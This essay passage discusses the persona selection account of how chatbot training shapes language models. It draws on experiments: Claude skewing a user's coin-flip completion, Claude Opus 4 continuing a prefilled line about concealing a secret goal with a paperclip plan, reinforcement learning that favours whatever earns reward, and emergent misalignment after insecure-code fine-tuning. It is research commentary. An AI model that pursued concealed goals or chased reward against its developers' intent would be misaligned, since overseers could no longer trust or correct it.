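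In one experiment, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a sentence in a user's message, in which the user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model gave heads an 88 percent chance and tails 1 percent. The pattern held across many pairs of tasks, while the model before chatbot training usually gave each side about 50 percent. Later training therefore made the Assistant's preferences influence text that was supposed to be the user's.

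The before-and-after comparison is unusually good evidence that training added something, but it is consistent with all the views. The monster might share the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits might leak into other characters. Outside conversations, chatbots mostly behave like ordinary text predictors. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file. A monster with its own plans would presumably act more purposefully.

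Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas because that is easier than building an agent from scratch. They compare this to how evolution adapted the same bones in vertebrate forelimbs for different uses. In one study they cite, under 1 percent of a chatbot's internal features were new since pre-training. They warn that new features may be harder to interpret, so researchers may be overlooking some. Reused parts could also serve a new aim, just as bats evolved flight with much the same bones as those in a human arm.

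*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the persona account fails once reinforcement learning is strong enough, because training then favors whatever earns reward, even if no human-like character would do it. Weaker training might still look like persona selection, so the essay asks where the change occurs and how to measure it. Developers greatly expanded this kind of training during 2025. Responding to the general worry, Marks and colleagues say they did not find that personas became a worse guide to behavior, but this is only an impression from experience. One of the researchers who measured the growing pull toward graders was unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted beforehand, so their result does not clearly count for or against it.

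### Comparing models with brains

The comparison with brains is most useful for designing tests. Developers can save a model before training, ask the saved and trained versions the same questions, and give identical copies different treatments. Doctors could not compare the Virginia schoolteacher with an identical man who lived in the same circumstances but had no tumor.

Asking a model about its past is no more reliable than asking a patient, and may be less so. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave the model this goal. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, so the model probably supplied a plausible ending to a sentence the researchers had started.

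The comparison is weaker for drives. A reader of Betley's essay likens a model's urge to complete rewarded tasks to addiction, because the urge can override the rest of its character. Reinforcement learning and addictive drugs may both create a strong attraction to something that had no appeal before. But a drug acts on a dopamine system that already makes an animal seek food and sex. A language model has no hunger or hormones, so it has no equivalent of the innate appetite that made sodium-starved rats seek salt.

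Fine-tuning also differs from a tumor in that developers choose the behavior they train for. Its closest clinical parallel is Heath's deliberate attempt to give B-19 a desire for women. A model trained to write insecure code can be expected to write it, but changes in its behavior in areas the training did not cover still need explaining.

Representing a motive should not count as having it, because almost every human motive appears somewhere in pre-training text. Otherwise, every aim that a person could describe would be latent in every large model, and any motive that appeared after fine-tuning would count as released rather than newly created. It is more informative to check how the Assistant behaved with little restraining it before the harmful training. Wang and colleagues did this with the helpful-only GPT-4o, which was not broadly malicious.
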